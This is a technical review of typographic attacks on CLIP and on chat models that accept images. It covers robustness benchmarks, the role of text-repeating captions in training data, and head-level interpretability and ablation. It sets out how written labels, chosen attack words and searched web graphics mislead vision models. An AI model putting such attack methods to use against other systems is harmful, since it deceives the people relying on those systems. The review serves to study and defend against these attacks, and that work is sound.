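Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five sizes of CLIP, all trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion images with captions. They report two figures for each model: object accuracy, the share of attacked images that it classified as the real object, and the attack-word rate, the share that it classified as the written word. Besides three of the photograph sets, they used a synthetic one, for which an image-editing model had added realistic text to ImageNet pictures. These are the results before any defence, with object accuracy first and attack-word rate second, in per cent. The models get larger from left to right:

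| Test set | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 42.0 | 50.3 / 45.8 | 61.0 / 32.5 |
| Disentangling | 52.2 / 44.4 | 51.7 / 47.8 | 46.1 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 41.1 | 48.3 / 51.1 |
| PAINT | 60.2 / 33.0 | 61.2 / 33.0 | 49.5 / 46.6 | 53.4 / 39.8 | 49.5 / 38.8 |
| Synthetic set | 54.6 / 33.0 | 58.2 / 32.9 | 56.6 / 36.9 | 57.0 / 36.4 | 62.3 / 31.0 |

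On RTA-100, object accuracy falls as model size increases, except that the largest model does best. ViT-g/14 does best on Disentangling, and one of the two smallest models does best on PAINT. Some of this variation is probably noise. Disentangling has only 180 photographs, so at an accuracy near 50% the margin of error from chance alone is about seven points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the photographs reuse only eight attack words. RTA-100 has a margin of about three points, so its differences are more reliable, but they don't show a steady gain from scale either. Westerhoff and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between model size and robustness among their 99 models.

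### What makes an attack more likely to work

In SCAM, average accuracy falls as the area of the note grows. The note's area includes the blank paper around the word, so it isn't comparable with the 7% or 8% of pixels that Goh and colleagues report, which covers only the printed letters.

There is less evidence about how the label's position matters. Goh and colleagues always put the text in the same eight places. The notes in SCAM are beside the object, so a word doesn't need to cover the object to mislead a model, but Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test a note in different positions within one scene.

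The digital versions of SCAM suggest that clean type is more effective than handwriting against CLIP. But this comparison doesn't isolate legibility, because a word in a uniform font may also differ in size and thickness from the handwritten original.

An attack word should work better when its meaning is close to the object's. The attack succeeds if the word makes the image more similar to the word's class than to the object's class. A photograph of a terrier is already fairly similar to "poodle", so a note reading "poodle" needs to add less similarity than one reading "toaster". On ImageNet, attacks that take the similarity between word and picture into account beat attacks that choose words at random. SCAM provides little evidence on this because its attack words are unrelated to the objects by design.

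The attack text doesn't have to be the name of the target class, as "meow" and "$$$" showed. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues extended this to text taken from web graphics and to the graphics themselves, with and without text. They used a program to search for the text and graphics that misled a model most. Their text attacks beat earlier typographic attacks, and they report that some combinations succeeded every time across five datasets.

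#### Training data and training length

Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, that were trained on different data. On the handwritten notes, object accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The best models were trained on variants of CommonPool, a web collection, while those trained on LAION data scored about 69%. OpenAI's ViT-B/16, trained on private data, scored 39.7%.

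The models also differed in how much training they had. According to their names, the CommonPool models processed about 1 billion image–text pairs, compared with 34 billion for the LAION-2B model. So the CommonPool models may be more robust partly because they had less training in which to learn to read. Results from some ViT-B/32 models that processed only 128 million pairs support this. These models chose the object for about 90% of the photographs whether or not the note was blank, so the words had almost no effect, but they are less accurate on clean pictures than a fully trained CLIP.

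The choice of training data matters even at equal training length. Among the models that processed 1 billion pairs, one scored 91.8% and another only 71.2%. The weaker one had trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as good matches, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passed the older model's weakness on to the new one.

Qraitem and colleagues report, by contrast, that curating the training data has minimal effect on the success of their attacks. The two findings may be compatible, because SCAM tests every model with the same fixed words, while an attacker can search for whatever still works on a model that resists the obvious ones. If so, the choice of training data protects less against attackers who search this way than against those who don't.

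#### Patch size and architecture

Smaller patches generally make a vision transformer more vulnerable, according to Westerhoff and colleagues. Among the LAION-2B models, ViT-B/32 did best, with 74.7%, and three of the four models with 14-pixel patches did worst, with 62% to 63%. Those three are also bigger, so comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 is a fairer test, because their networks are similar but their patch sizes differ. *SCAM* gives results for both models trained on each of six datasets, and ViT-B/32 did better with five of them. With OpenAI's data, the difference was 21 points. A plausible reason is that a 32-pixel patch can contain several letters, which makes them harder to tell apart.

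Patch size may also explain most of the transformers' apparent advantage over ResNets. OpenAI's transformers averaged 43.6% on the handwritten notes and its ResNets 35.8%. Without ViT-B/32, the transformers' average drops to 37.9%. So the ResNets in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons are about as easy to fool as the transformers in which others have traced attention heads, unless the transformers' patches are large.

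### The list of candidate classes

SCAM offers the model only two labels, the object and the attack word, so every answer that isn't the object is the attack word. If nothing else changes, adding more labels can lower the number of images assigned to each of these two but can't raise it. On RTA-100, Liu and colleagues' smallest model chose the object for 56.3% of the images and the attack word for 30.8%, so it gave some other answer for the remaining 12.9%. Those answers may be ordinary mistakes, or cases in which the attack word weakened the match with the object but wasn't chosen itself.

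Comparing numbers from different papers is therefore risky. Westerhoff and colleagues also ran LAION-2B models on RTA-100, and got 64.2% for ViT-B/16 and 58.5% for ViT-bigG/14. Liu and colleagues got 56.3% and 61.0%, which reverses the order. A longer list could explain why Liu and colleagues got a lower figure for the small model, but not why they got a higher one for the large model, so the two teams' tests must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the captions.

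The list of classes also determines whether an attack can succeed. If the list doesn't include "taxi", a note reading "taxi" can't make CLIP answer "taxi", though it might still make CLIP more likely to answer "bus". SCAM has no caption that describes both the object and the note, so its results can't show how much information about the object the embedding has lost.

### Chat models

Chat models that accept images typically feed the output of an image encoder to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave twelve of them the SCAM photographs, asked what the image showed and offered the object and the attack word as options. When the notes were blank, all twelve chose the object more than 97% of the time. When the attack word was written on the note, GPT-4o still chose the object 96.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 91.1% of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA,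 an open model, did so only 58.4% of the time. Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones.

Versions with a larger language model were usually harder to fool. LLaVA's score rose from 58.0% with 13 billion parameters to 84.9% with 34 billion. Exceptions included Gemma 3, which scored lower with 12 billion parameters (52.0%) than with 4 billion (58.1%).

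All the LLaVA models in the test use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px. As a zero-shot classifier, that encoder chose the object for only 33.9% of the same photographs. The largest LLaVA did far better with it, so the encoder's output must often contain enough information to identify the object. That information may be in the patch tokens rather than the image embedding. Liu and colleagues note that chat models often have no class token and rely on the patch tokens, which could retain evidence of the object even if the word dominates the class token.

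Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with a more robust encoder, expecting the whole model to become more robust. On its own, the encoder loses 25 points to handwritten notes, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. The new version of LLaVA did no better on SCAM, and its scores on other benchmarks fell. Swapping the encoder changes every neuron and attention head in it at once, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which of them transmit the written word. *Dyslexify* instead switches off selected attention heads within one encoder, which improved performance on attacked images by up to about 22%.

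## Studies of the training data

CLIP learned to read because many of its training images contain writing, which often helps to pick out the right caption. Two studies from 2023 measured how often this happens in public web data, then trained new models on altered data to see what changed.

### How a caption rewards reading

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, by Yiqi Lin, Conghui He and colleagues, lists some captions from LAION-2B. One of them, "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", describes a product with the words "Best Sheep Trainer Alive" on it. The caption is typical of the alt text (the description that a web page stores for an image) that shops write.

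Suppose this pair is in a batch with seven other captions about frosted glass mugs, and no other caption in the batch mentions sheep. A model that recognises mugs but can't read can narrow the choice to eight captions. If it gives each a probability of 1/8, its loss on this image is ln 8, or about 2.1. A model that recognises the word "sheep" but not mugs can give the right caption nearly all the probability, which brings its loss close to zero.

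Training also affects the two models differently from then on. If *p* is the probability of the right caption and *s* is the logit scale, the loss on this image falls at a rate of *s*(1 − *p*) as the right caption's similarity rises. For the first model, *p* = 1/8 and the rate is 87.5% of its maximum, so the model keeps learning from this pair to tell this mug from the others, and the printed words may be the only difference between them. For the second model, *p* = 0.99 and the rate is 1% of its maximum, so the model learns little more from the pair about what mugs look like.

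Reading the words in an image helps CLIP match it to its caption only if the caption repeats them. If the alt text were "Frosted glass mug, front view", reading the words on the mug wouldn't help. The loss therefore rewards reading more strongly when captions repeat the text in their images more often.

### What the first CLIP models could read

CLIP's ability to read text seemed to keep improving during its development, and Radford and colleagues measured it on five datasets. The last column of the table gives the best score from a linear probe on any of 56 other image models. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for Hateful Memes, which uses the area under the ROC curve, where guessing would score 50.

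| Dataset | Material | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | Best other model, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 88.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 51.0 | – | – |
| IIIT5K | single words cropped from photographs | 90.0 | – | – |
| Hateful Memes | pictures with text on them | 63.3 | 77.3 | 58.6 |
| Rendered SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 67.9 | 80.5 | 59.0 |

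The last of these is the most informative about meaning. The team rendered sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as black text on a white background and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The pictures contain only letters, so the probe can succeed only if CLIP's image encoder represents something related to the text's meaning. CLIP scored 80.5%, while the other image models barely beat guessing. A simple language model that combines the vectors of the words without regard to their order does about as well on the actual text, at 80%, and the best language models of the time got 97.5%. So CLIP seems to have represented which words were in the picture, and perhaps not much about how they fit together.

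CLIP read digitally rendered words best. On handwritten MNIST digits, its zero-shot accuracy was below the 92.5% that a linear classifier gets from raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for similar images and found almost none, whereas digitally rendered text was common. This is early evidence that CLIP learned to read the kinds of text its training data contained. The lack of similar images doesn't fully explain the low score, though, because a linear probe on CLIP's features got 99.2% on the same digits. The encoder could evidently tell the digits apart but had not connected them with their names.

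### How often captions repeat the words in images

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Lin and colleagues studied LAION-2B instead. They ran the text-recognition program DeepSolo on nearly two billion images and compared the words it found with each image's caption. They called a caption a "parrot caption" if it repeated at least one of these words.

The program found text in 54.6% of the images. In 33% of all pairs, or 61% of those with text in the image, the caption repeated at least one word from the image exactly. (The paper's introduction gives over 90% instead of 61%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Of all the words in the captions, 15% also appeared in the image, or 30% if near matches are included to allow for letters the program misread. The team sorted the collection into 100 groups by appearance, and every group contained images with text. These images included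 posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides.

These figures can be too low because DeepSolo misses words, especially in images with more than a hundred of them. They can also be too high because the matching procedure seems to count any shared word, so a caption could qualify as a parrot caption just because both it and the image contain "the".

A check by hand gave similar numbers. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked at 500 random pairs from LAION and sorted them by what in the image matched the caption:

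| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

Reading the text in the image would therefore help to find the caption in about 40% of the pairs, and in half of those nothing else would help. Many of the text-only images were book covers.

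LAION may contain more of these pairs than the web in general, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter them. They discarded any pair whose image–caption similarity was below about 0.28, and a model that can read text in images will tend to give higher scores to pairs whose captions repeat that text. Lin and colleagues compared LAION-2B with Conceptual 12M, whose makers filtered image–text pairs by rules, without CLIP. In Conceptual 12M, 37% of images contained text, and 6% of caption words appeared in the image, compared with 15% of caption words in LAION. The collections also differ in other ways, so CLIP's filter may not explain the whole gap. But SCAM later found that training on CLIP-filtered pairs also produced a model that was easier to fool with typographic attacks.

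This loop can't explain how OpenAI's own CLIP learned to read, because there was no earlier CLIP to filter its training data. Radford and colleagues describe their image-text pairs as unfiltered, so ordinary web data must have been enough to teach it.

### Removing the words from the image

If CLIP relies on the written words to match an image with its caption, painting over them should lower the similarity. Lin and colleagues tested this on LAION images with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They filled in the area of the text from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they also filled in areas of the kind that text had occupied in other images, which damages the picture without specifically removing the words. The average similarities were:

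| Image | Similarity with caption |
|---|---|
| No text to begin with | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text removed | 0.297 |
| Control for removing all text | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption removed | 0.299 |
| Control for removing the repeated words | 0.334 |

Removing only the words that the caption repeats lowers the similarity by about 0.035 more than the control does. With a logit scale of 100 and the other captions' similarities unchanged, this would divide the odds of the right caption by about 32. Removing the rest of the text as well makes almost no further difference, so nearly all of the effect comes from the repeated words.

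The average image still scored above LAION's cut-off of 0.28 after all its text was removed, so the pictures contribute to the score as well. Some images scored higher without their text, including one of a bag with "EMILY" on it, a name that had little to do with the caption. The size of the text didn't matter much, and small words could raise the score as much as large ones.

The team also rendered hundreds of thousands of common words and phrases as images and measured each image's similarity to the same words as text. Longer words scored higher, but two-word phrases scored lower once they became very long. The researchers therefore suspected that CLIP reads word by word, which would fit the sentiment test.

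### Training on chosen subsets

Up to this point, the evidence shows that a finished CLIP uses repeated words and that its kind of data is full of them. To find out whether the data cause the reading, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, each with three million pairs. These are the models' zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Training subset | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
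|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| No image contains text | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| Every image contains text | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Every image contains text, but captions repeat none of it | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Every image contains text, and captions repeat it for at least 30% of their words | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Every image contains text, and captions repeat it for all of their words | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The models are all weak because three million pairs is very little data, but the differences between them are large. Text in the images did almost no harm if the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions consisted entirely of words repeated from the images, the models learned almost nothing about what objects look like. The pattern was the same with twelve million pairs.

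The models trained only on images with text were also the best at matching rendered words with the same words as text. For Conceptual 12M, the paper reports that the ResNet-50's average similarity was 0.121 after training on images without text, 0.186 after training on a random sample and 0.220 after training on only images with text. This is the most direct evidence that CLIP learns to read from its training data. However, the average covers only correct matches, and the paper doesn't subtract the score for mismatched words. A model whose similarities are high for every pair, right or wrong, would therefore score well without reading well.

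Past a certain point, raising the share of repeated words in the captions stopped improving reading. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions with a higher share of them tend to be shorter.

Pairs whose captions only repeat the text in the image presumably include many book covers and slogans, but few dogs or bicycles. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the shortage of ordinary objects rather than from the repetition.

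For a larger test, the team removed every LAION-2B image in which the program had detected text, filtered the rest for quality, and trained a model on the remaining 107 million pairs. The model's similarity for rendered words was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% and 66.6%, but those models had trained on 400 million and two billion pairs, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing text.

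### Masking text to decide what to keep

Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures. Maini and colleagues wanted to remove only the image-caption pairs that depend on the text. Their method, T-MARS, finds the text in each image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and uses an existing CLIP model to compare the masked image with the caption. It then discards the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity. The new model trains on the remaining images with their text intact.

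On the 500 hand-sorted pairs, the method discarded 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched. It was fairly imprecise, keeping only 46 of the 96 in which both matched and discarding 76 of the 234 with no text. Filtering with it still improved the models, all of which processed the same total number of examples. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 trained on the filtered set reached 32.5% on ImageNet, compared with 26.3% for the whole pool. Dropping pairs whose caption shared five consecutive characters with the text in the image gave 29.1%. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP similarity gave 25.7%, slightly worse than no filtering, so the gain came from the masking rather than the smaller set.

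A smaller experiment by Maini and colleagues says more about causes. They started from photographs with captions and made several versions of the same pairs. In some, they wrote the caption's title over the photograph, in others a few unrelated words. They also wrote the title over an unrelated picture, so that only the text matched. They then added different amounts of each kind to a fixed training set and measured how accuracy on ten ImageNet classes changed. Per million added pairs, in the paper's units, the effects were:

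| Added pairs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph without text | +0.23 |
| Photograph with unrelated text | +0.24 |
| Photograph with matching text | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with matching text | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture without text | −0.80 |

Image-caption pairs that a model can match only by reading were about as harmful as pairs with the wrong image, but adding text that matched the caption to a relevant photograph did no harm. This goes against a simple interpretation of the mug example, in which the printed words should leave the model little reason to learn from the picture. However, each model trained for only 600 steps and may never have learned to read well enough for the words to have this effect.

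When the team tested the three kinds of photograph, it also had to include 90,000 text-only pairs from the start. Without them, the models easily treated the writing as noise, even when it matched the caption. Text that only confirms the picture may not be enough to teach reading, and a model seems to need some pairs that it can match only by reading. A fifth of the LAION sample consisted of such pairs. This explanation rests on a remark about a small experiment in the paper's appendix and needs a larger test, but it is more specific than "the web is full of text".

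### Shortcut or valid cue

Machine-learning researchers call a feature a shortcut if it lowers the training loss but fails at the task they care about. Both studies treat written text more or less this way. Lin and colleagues call the models' reading of text a bias and compare the models to parrots. Maini and colleagues are more careful and say that text-only pairs are wasteful if the goal is to learn only visual features.

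That condition matters because many people want a model to read. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on similar subsets. Training on images with text raised its accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 71.1% to 68.9%. They also acknowledge that slogans and brand logos convey some things only through text.

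The stronger argument for the other side is that labels are usually true. In the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted, 248 matched the caption in some way and had text in the image, and in 80% of these the text itself matched. A model that ignored this evidence would be worse at predicting captions. (The figure is probably lower for the web as a whole, because CLIP had helped to choose the pairs.)

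The same inference can be right for web images and wrong for the labelled apple, as an invented example shows. Suppose the fruit alone favours "apple" over "iPod" by 50 to 1, and the word "iPod" is visible in one in five web images with captions about iPods but one in 10,000 with captions about apples. The word then favours "iPod" by 2,000 to 1, and if the fruit and the word are independent evidence, the combined odds are 40 to 1 for "iPod". That is the right answer for an image drawn at random from the web. But an attacker puts the word on the apple because it is false, so the word is not evidence for an iPod, and the odds should stay at 50 to 1 for the apple.

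Whether reading counts as a shortcut depends on where the images come from and on whether the user wants a likely caption or the name of the object, so not all reading is a bias. CLIP mainly lacks a way to tell a label from other writing. A person can see that a sticky note isn't part of an apple, but learning this would barely reduce CLIP's training loss as long as nearly every visible word is either true or irrelevant. Removing visible text from the training images would make the model ignore the note, but also the name on a medicine bottle.

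### What retraining can show about causes

Recordings and ablations can show how a finished model uses text, but not whether it would have developed the same neurons and heads if trained on other data. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the vulnerability to typographic attacks as built into the attention circuit, while *Dyslexify* attributes it to CLIP's reliance on text for training. Both can be true, because the first claim is about how the finished network makes the error and the second is about why training produced such a network.

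Retraining can test the second kind of statement if the training sets differ only in the suspected cause. The small experiment in *T-MARS* comes close, because it uses the same captions and photographs, with and without text in the photographs, whereas the LAION subsets contain different images. Small experiments may also underestimate how much the loss rewards reading. Lin and colleagues trained their smallest models on batches of 4,096 pairs, an eighth of OpenAI's batch size, so the model would have had fewer other mugs to distinguish a given mug from.

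Neither study reports how its retrained models respond to a misleading label. Lin and colleagues showed that less text in training lowers similarity for rendered words. It seems likely that such a model would also be harder to fool, but they tested clean images. They released the model they trained without text, so someone could test it on the handwritten notes in SCAM. A better experiment would train two models on the same images, one with the original captions and one with the repeated words removed, and then test both on the mislabeled apple.

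## Decomposing the image embedding with text

Decomposing the image embedding is one way to look for the parts of a CLIP vision transformer that read text. Retraining can't identify these parts, though it can show what kind of data teaches CLIP to read. The embedding is a sum of vectors, one from each component, and all of them lie in the space that images and texts share. A researcher can therefore compare a single attention head's contribution with a phrase such as "A photo with the letter V", much as CLIP compares a whole image with a caption.

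Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) turned this idea into a method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They applied it to three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

### The embedding as a sum

The residual stream makes the class token's final value the sum of its starting value *z*₀ and the outputs of all the components. The projection that turns this sum into the embedding, written *P*, is linear, so it can act on each term separately. Splitting each head's output by position in the image as well gives

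$$u=Pz_0+\sum_{\ell}Pm_{\ell}+\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,\ell,h},\qquad c_{i,\ell,h}=\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\,P\,W^{\ell,h}z_i^{\ell-1}$$

Here *m*_ℓ is what the MLP in layer ℓ adds to the class token, and *z*ᵢ is the layer's input at position *i*. *W* is a fixed matrix for head *h*, and *α*ᵢ is the weight that the head gives to position *i* when it updates the class token. Each head's weights add up to one.

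The normalisation before the projection complicates this slightly, because it divides the class token by a number that depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues compute that number for each image and treat it as a constant, which makes the sum exact for that image.

Summing the terms *c* over all positions gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of one position. The dot product of the image embedding with a text embedding *v* splits in the same way, so we can calculate how much each head or patch adds to the match with "iPod".

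### Which layers contribute directly

To find out which terms matter, the team used mean ablation, which replaces a term with its average across images rather than with zero. The average is better because a component may add nearly the same vector to every image's embedding. That constant part doesn't help distinguish images, but removing it could shift the scores of all the classes.

They first replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once. This lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points for ViT-B/16 (from 70.2% to 67.0%), 1.1 points for ViT-L/14 and about 1.7 points for ViT-H/14.

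They then did the same to the attention layers, working forward from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell drastically. So nearly everything in the embedding that distinguishes ImageNet classes comes directly from these late layers.

The ablation measures only a component's direct effect, because it changes what the component adds to the final sum while all the later layers still receive its original output. An MLP could recognise the word "iPod" at the patches under the note, and a late head could then copy the result to the class token. The decomposition would attribute the whole effect to the head, the last component to handle the information, even though the MLP had read the word.

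### TextSpan

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the last four layers contain 64 heads. To label them, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It looks for a short list of phrases whose embeddings account for as much as possible of the variation in a head's output from image to image. If *c*ₖ is the head's contribution for image *k*, *c̄* is its average over *K* images, and Proj_T is the projection onto the space spanned by the phrases in the list *T*, the aim is to maximise

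$$V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T\,(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2$$

Without the restriction to phrases, this would be principal component analysis, which has an exact solution but returns directions without names. With the restriction there is no such formula, so TextSpan chooses phrases greedily, one at a time. It starts with the head's contributions for all the images and the embeddings of all the candidate phrases, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span. It then repeats these steps:

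1. Take the dot product of every phrase with every contribution.
2. Choose the phrase *r* whose dot products vary most across the images, and add it to the list.
3. Subtract from every contribution *c* the part that lies along the chosen phrase, which leaves *c* − (*c*·*r*/‖*r*‖²)*r*.
4. Do the same to every remaining phrase, and return to the first step.

The subtraction stops the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms. Suppose a head's output varies strongly along the direction for "dog". "Puppy" would also score highly in the first round, but most of its direction disappears once the algorithm removes "dog". A phrase can therefore be missing from a head's list even though the head's output varies strongly along that phrase's direction.

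ChatGPT generated the 3,498 candidate image descriptions. The team first asked for general descriptions, then looked at the results and asked for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. TextSpan can only return descriptions from this list, so a head whose real role isn't on it will get the nearest available label.

As a check, the team replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 phrases, and all other contributions with their averages. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model. This is limited support for the labels, because the model divides its 1,024-dimensional vectors among 16 heads. One head's output can therefore vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 phrases will nearly fill that space whatever they mean. The better evidence is that with as few as ten phrases per head, the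 ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random directions.

### What the late heads do

For some heads, the first five phrases have an obvious theme. These are among the clearest, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Head | Theme | Examples from its top five phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | places in the world | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
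| Layer 22, head 1 | shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 2 | kinds of setting | "Urban subway station", "Urban park greenery" |
| Layer 22, head 6 | animals | "Curious wildlife", "Image with a dragonfly" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | colours | "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | numbers | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |

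The team also used single heads to search for similar images, comparing two images by the dot product of one head's contributions for each. A search with a colour head matched a black-and-white object to other black-and-white objects, and a search with a counting head matched a picture of two objects to other pictures of pairs. These searches compare images only with other images, so they support the heads' labels without relying on the phrases again.

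Many other heads have no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may have no coherent role, that the list may lack the right phrases, or that some make sense only in combination. It is also unclear why any heads specialise. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment* (2024) treats specialisation as a by-product of large-scale training and leaves open whether it is systematic.

#### Heads described by letters

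The paper's appendix gives the top five phrases for the late heads of ViT-L/14. Several of them mention letters:

| Head | Letters in the top five | The other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 8 | V, F, D, T, X | none |
| Layer 23, head 11 | N, J | "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin", "Unusual angle" |
| Layer 20, head 5 | K | Samoa, urban nostalgia, the Colorado Rockies, "Serendipitous discovery" |
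| Layer 20, head 9 | R | an Asian temple, city nightlife, mosaics, a desert |
| Layer 21, head 4 | R | dogs, a bridge, dramatic skies, castle walls |

The second phrase for head 5 of layer 21, "Artwork featuring typographic patterns", is also related to text, but the head's other phrases concern a facial expression, a big object, a landscape and motion. The text-related phrases are all about letters or lettering, and none is about a written word or a sign.

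Head 8 of layer 22, which the team labels "Letters", is the best candidate for a text-reading head. TextSpan removes each chosen direction before it looks for the next, so five letters in a row suggest that the head's output differs from letter to letter. If the head only signalled the presence of writing, the first letter's direction should have accounted for most of the variation in its output. But the finding doesn't show that this head carries the meaning of "iPod" to the class token. The team had deliberately added letters to the list of phrases TextSpan chose from, and didn't test any images with misleading labels. The lists also don't show what makes the head's output vary, so it might respond to letter-shaped jewellery and monograms as well as to print.

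If its label is right, head 4 of layer 21 carries some information about letters, dogs and bridges, so switching it off would remove information about all three. The phrases for the numbers head mention both groups of people and written numbers, so that head could be counting objects, reading digits or doing both.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues did test one use of their labels on a different misleading cue, the background of an image. The Waterbirds dataset combines birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another. Some waterbirds appear in front of forests and some landbirds in front of lakes, and a model that relies on the background gets these wrong. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

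The team went through the TextSpan phrases by hand and marked the heads that seemed to represent geographical places or kinds of setting. They then replaced the direct contributions of all these heads with their averages. (One table caption in the paper speaks of setting them to zero instead.) For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The worst-group accuracies were:

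| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L/14, the worst group was landbirds on water. Accuracy on waterbirds on land also rose, from 66.2% to 77.8%, while accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds hardly changed. Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. Removing heads could therefore undo most of the harm done by the background without retraining, and the labels were good enough to use for choosing which heads to remove.

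The other two models gained less, and their accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 86.1% to 80.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 69.8% to 62.3% for ViT-H/14, presumably because water is real evidence for a waterbird. A written label is also real evidence in most web images, so removing text-reading heads is likely to reduce accuracy on images whose labels are true. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) builds on these text labels for heads in later work on such biases, which can involve gender as well as background.

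### How an ablation could flip the answer

The same arithmetic shows how ablating text-reading heads could turn "iPod" back into "apple". What decides between the two names is the margin, which is the image's similarity with "apple" minus its similarity with "iPod". If *v* is the text embedding of each name, scaled to length one, the margin is a sum over components:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{\ell,h}\frac{c_{\ell,h}\cdot(v_{\text{apple}}-v_{\text{iPod}})}{\lVert u\rVert}+\text{(other terms)}$$

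Take an apple with a note on it, again with invented numbers, and suppose the other terms cancel out. The heads that respond to the object add +0.03 to the margin. The text-reading heads add −0.05. Over many ordinary images, the text-reading heads add −0.01 on average, and mean ablation sets them to this value:

| | Object heads | Text-reading heads | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | iPod |
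| Text-reading heads at their average | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 | apple |

With a logit scale of 100, "iPod" has a probability of about 88% before the ablation, and "apple" has about 88% after it. The object heads contribute exactly the same amount in both rows. The model's answer changes because the text no longer outweighs the evidence for the apple.

This calculation holds the embedding's length ‖*u*‖ fixed, but changing some of the contributions also changes that length. CLIP divides by it before comparing the image with the names. Both similarities have the same divisor, so a new length can change the size of the margin but not which name scores higher. If the embedding became 10% shorter, for instance, the margin after the ablation would be about 0.022.

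The ablation could also fail. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so an object head that attends partly to the note attends less to the fruit. Its contribution might then drop from +0.03 to +0.005. The same ablation of the text-reading heads would leave a margin of −0.005, and the answer would still be "iPod". Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the ablation works on real images, and a later section covers them.

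### Which patches contribute

When the contributions are grouped by position instead of by head, each patch's score for any given phrase is the dot product of its contribution with the phrase's embedding. The scores form a heat map over the image. Gandelsman and colleagues computed such a map for a photograph of Paris, using head 13 of layer 22 alone and the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France". The patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most.

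To measure the maps' accuracy, the team used 4,276 ImageNet images on which people had outlined the object, a kind of label CLIP had never trained on. They computed a heat map for the name of the class, subtracted the average map over all class names, and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object. This classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they compared. On mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover, the scores were 54.5% and 47.5%.

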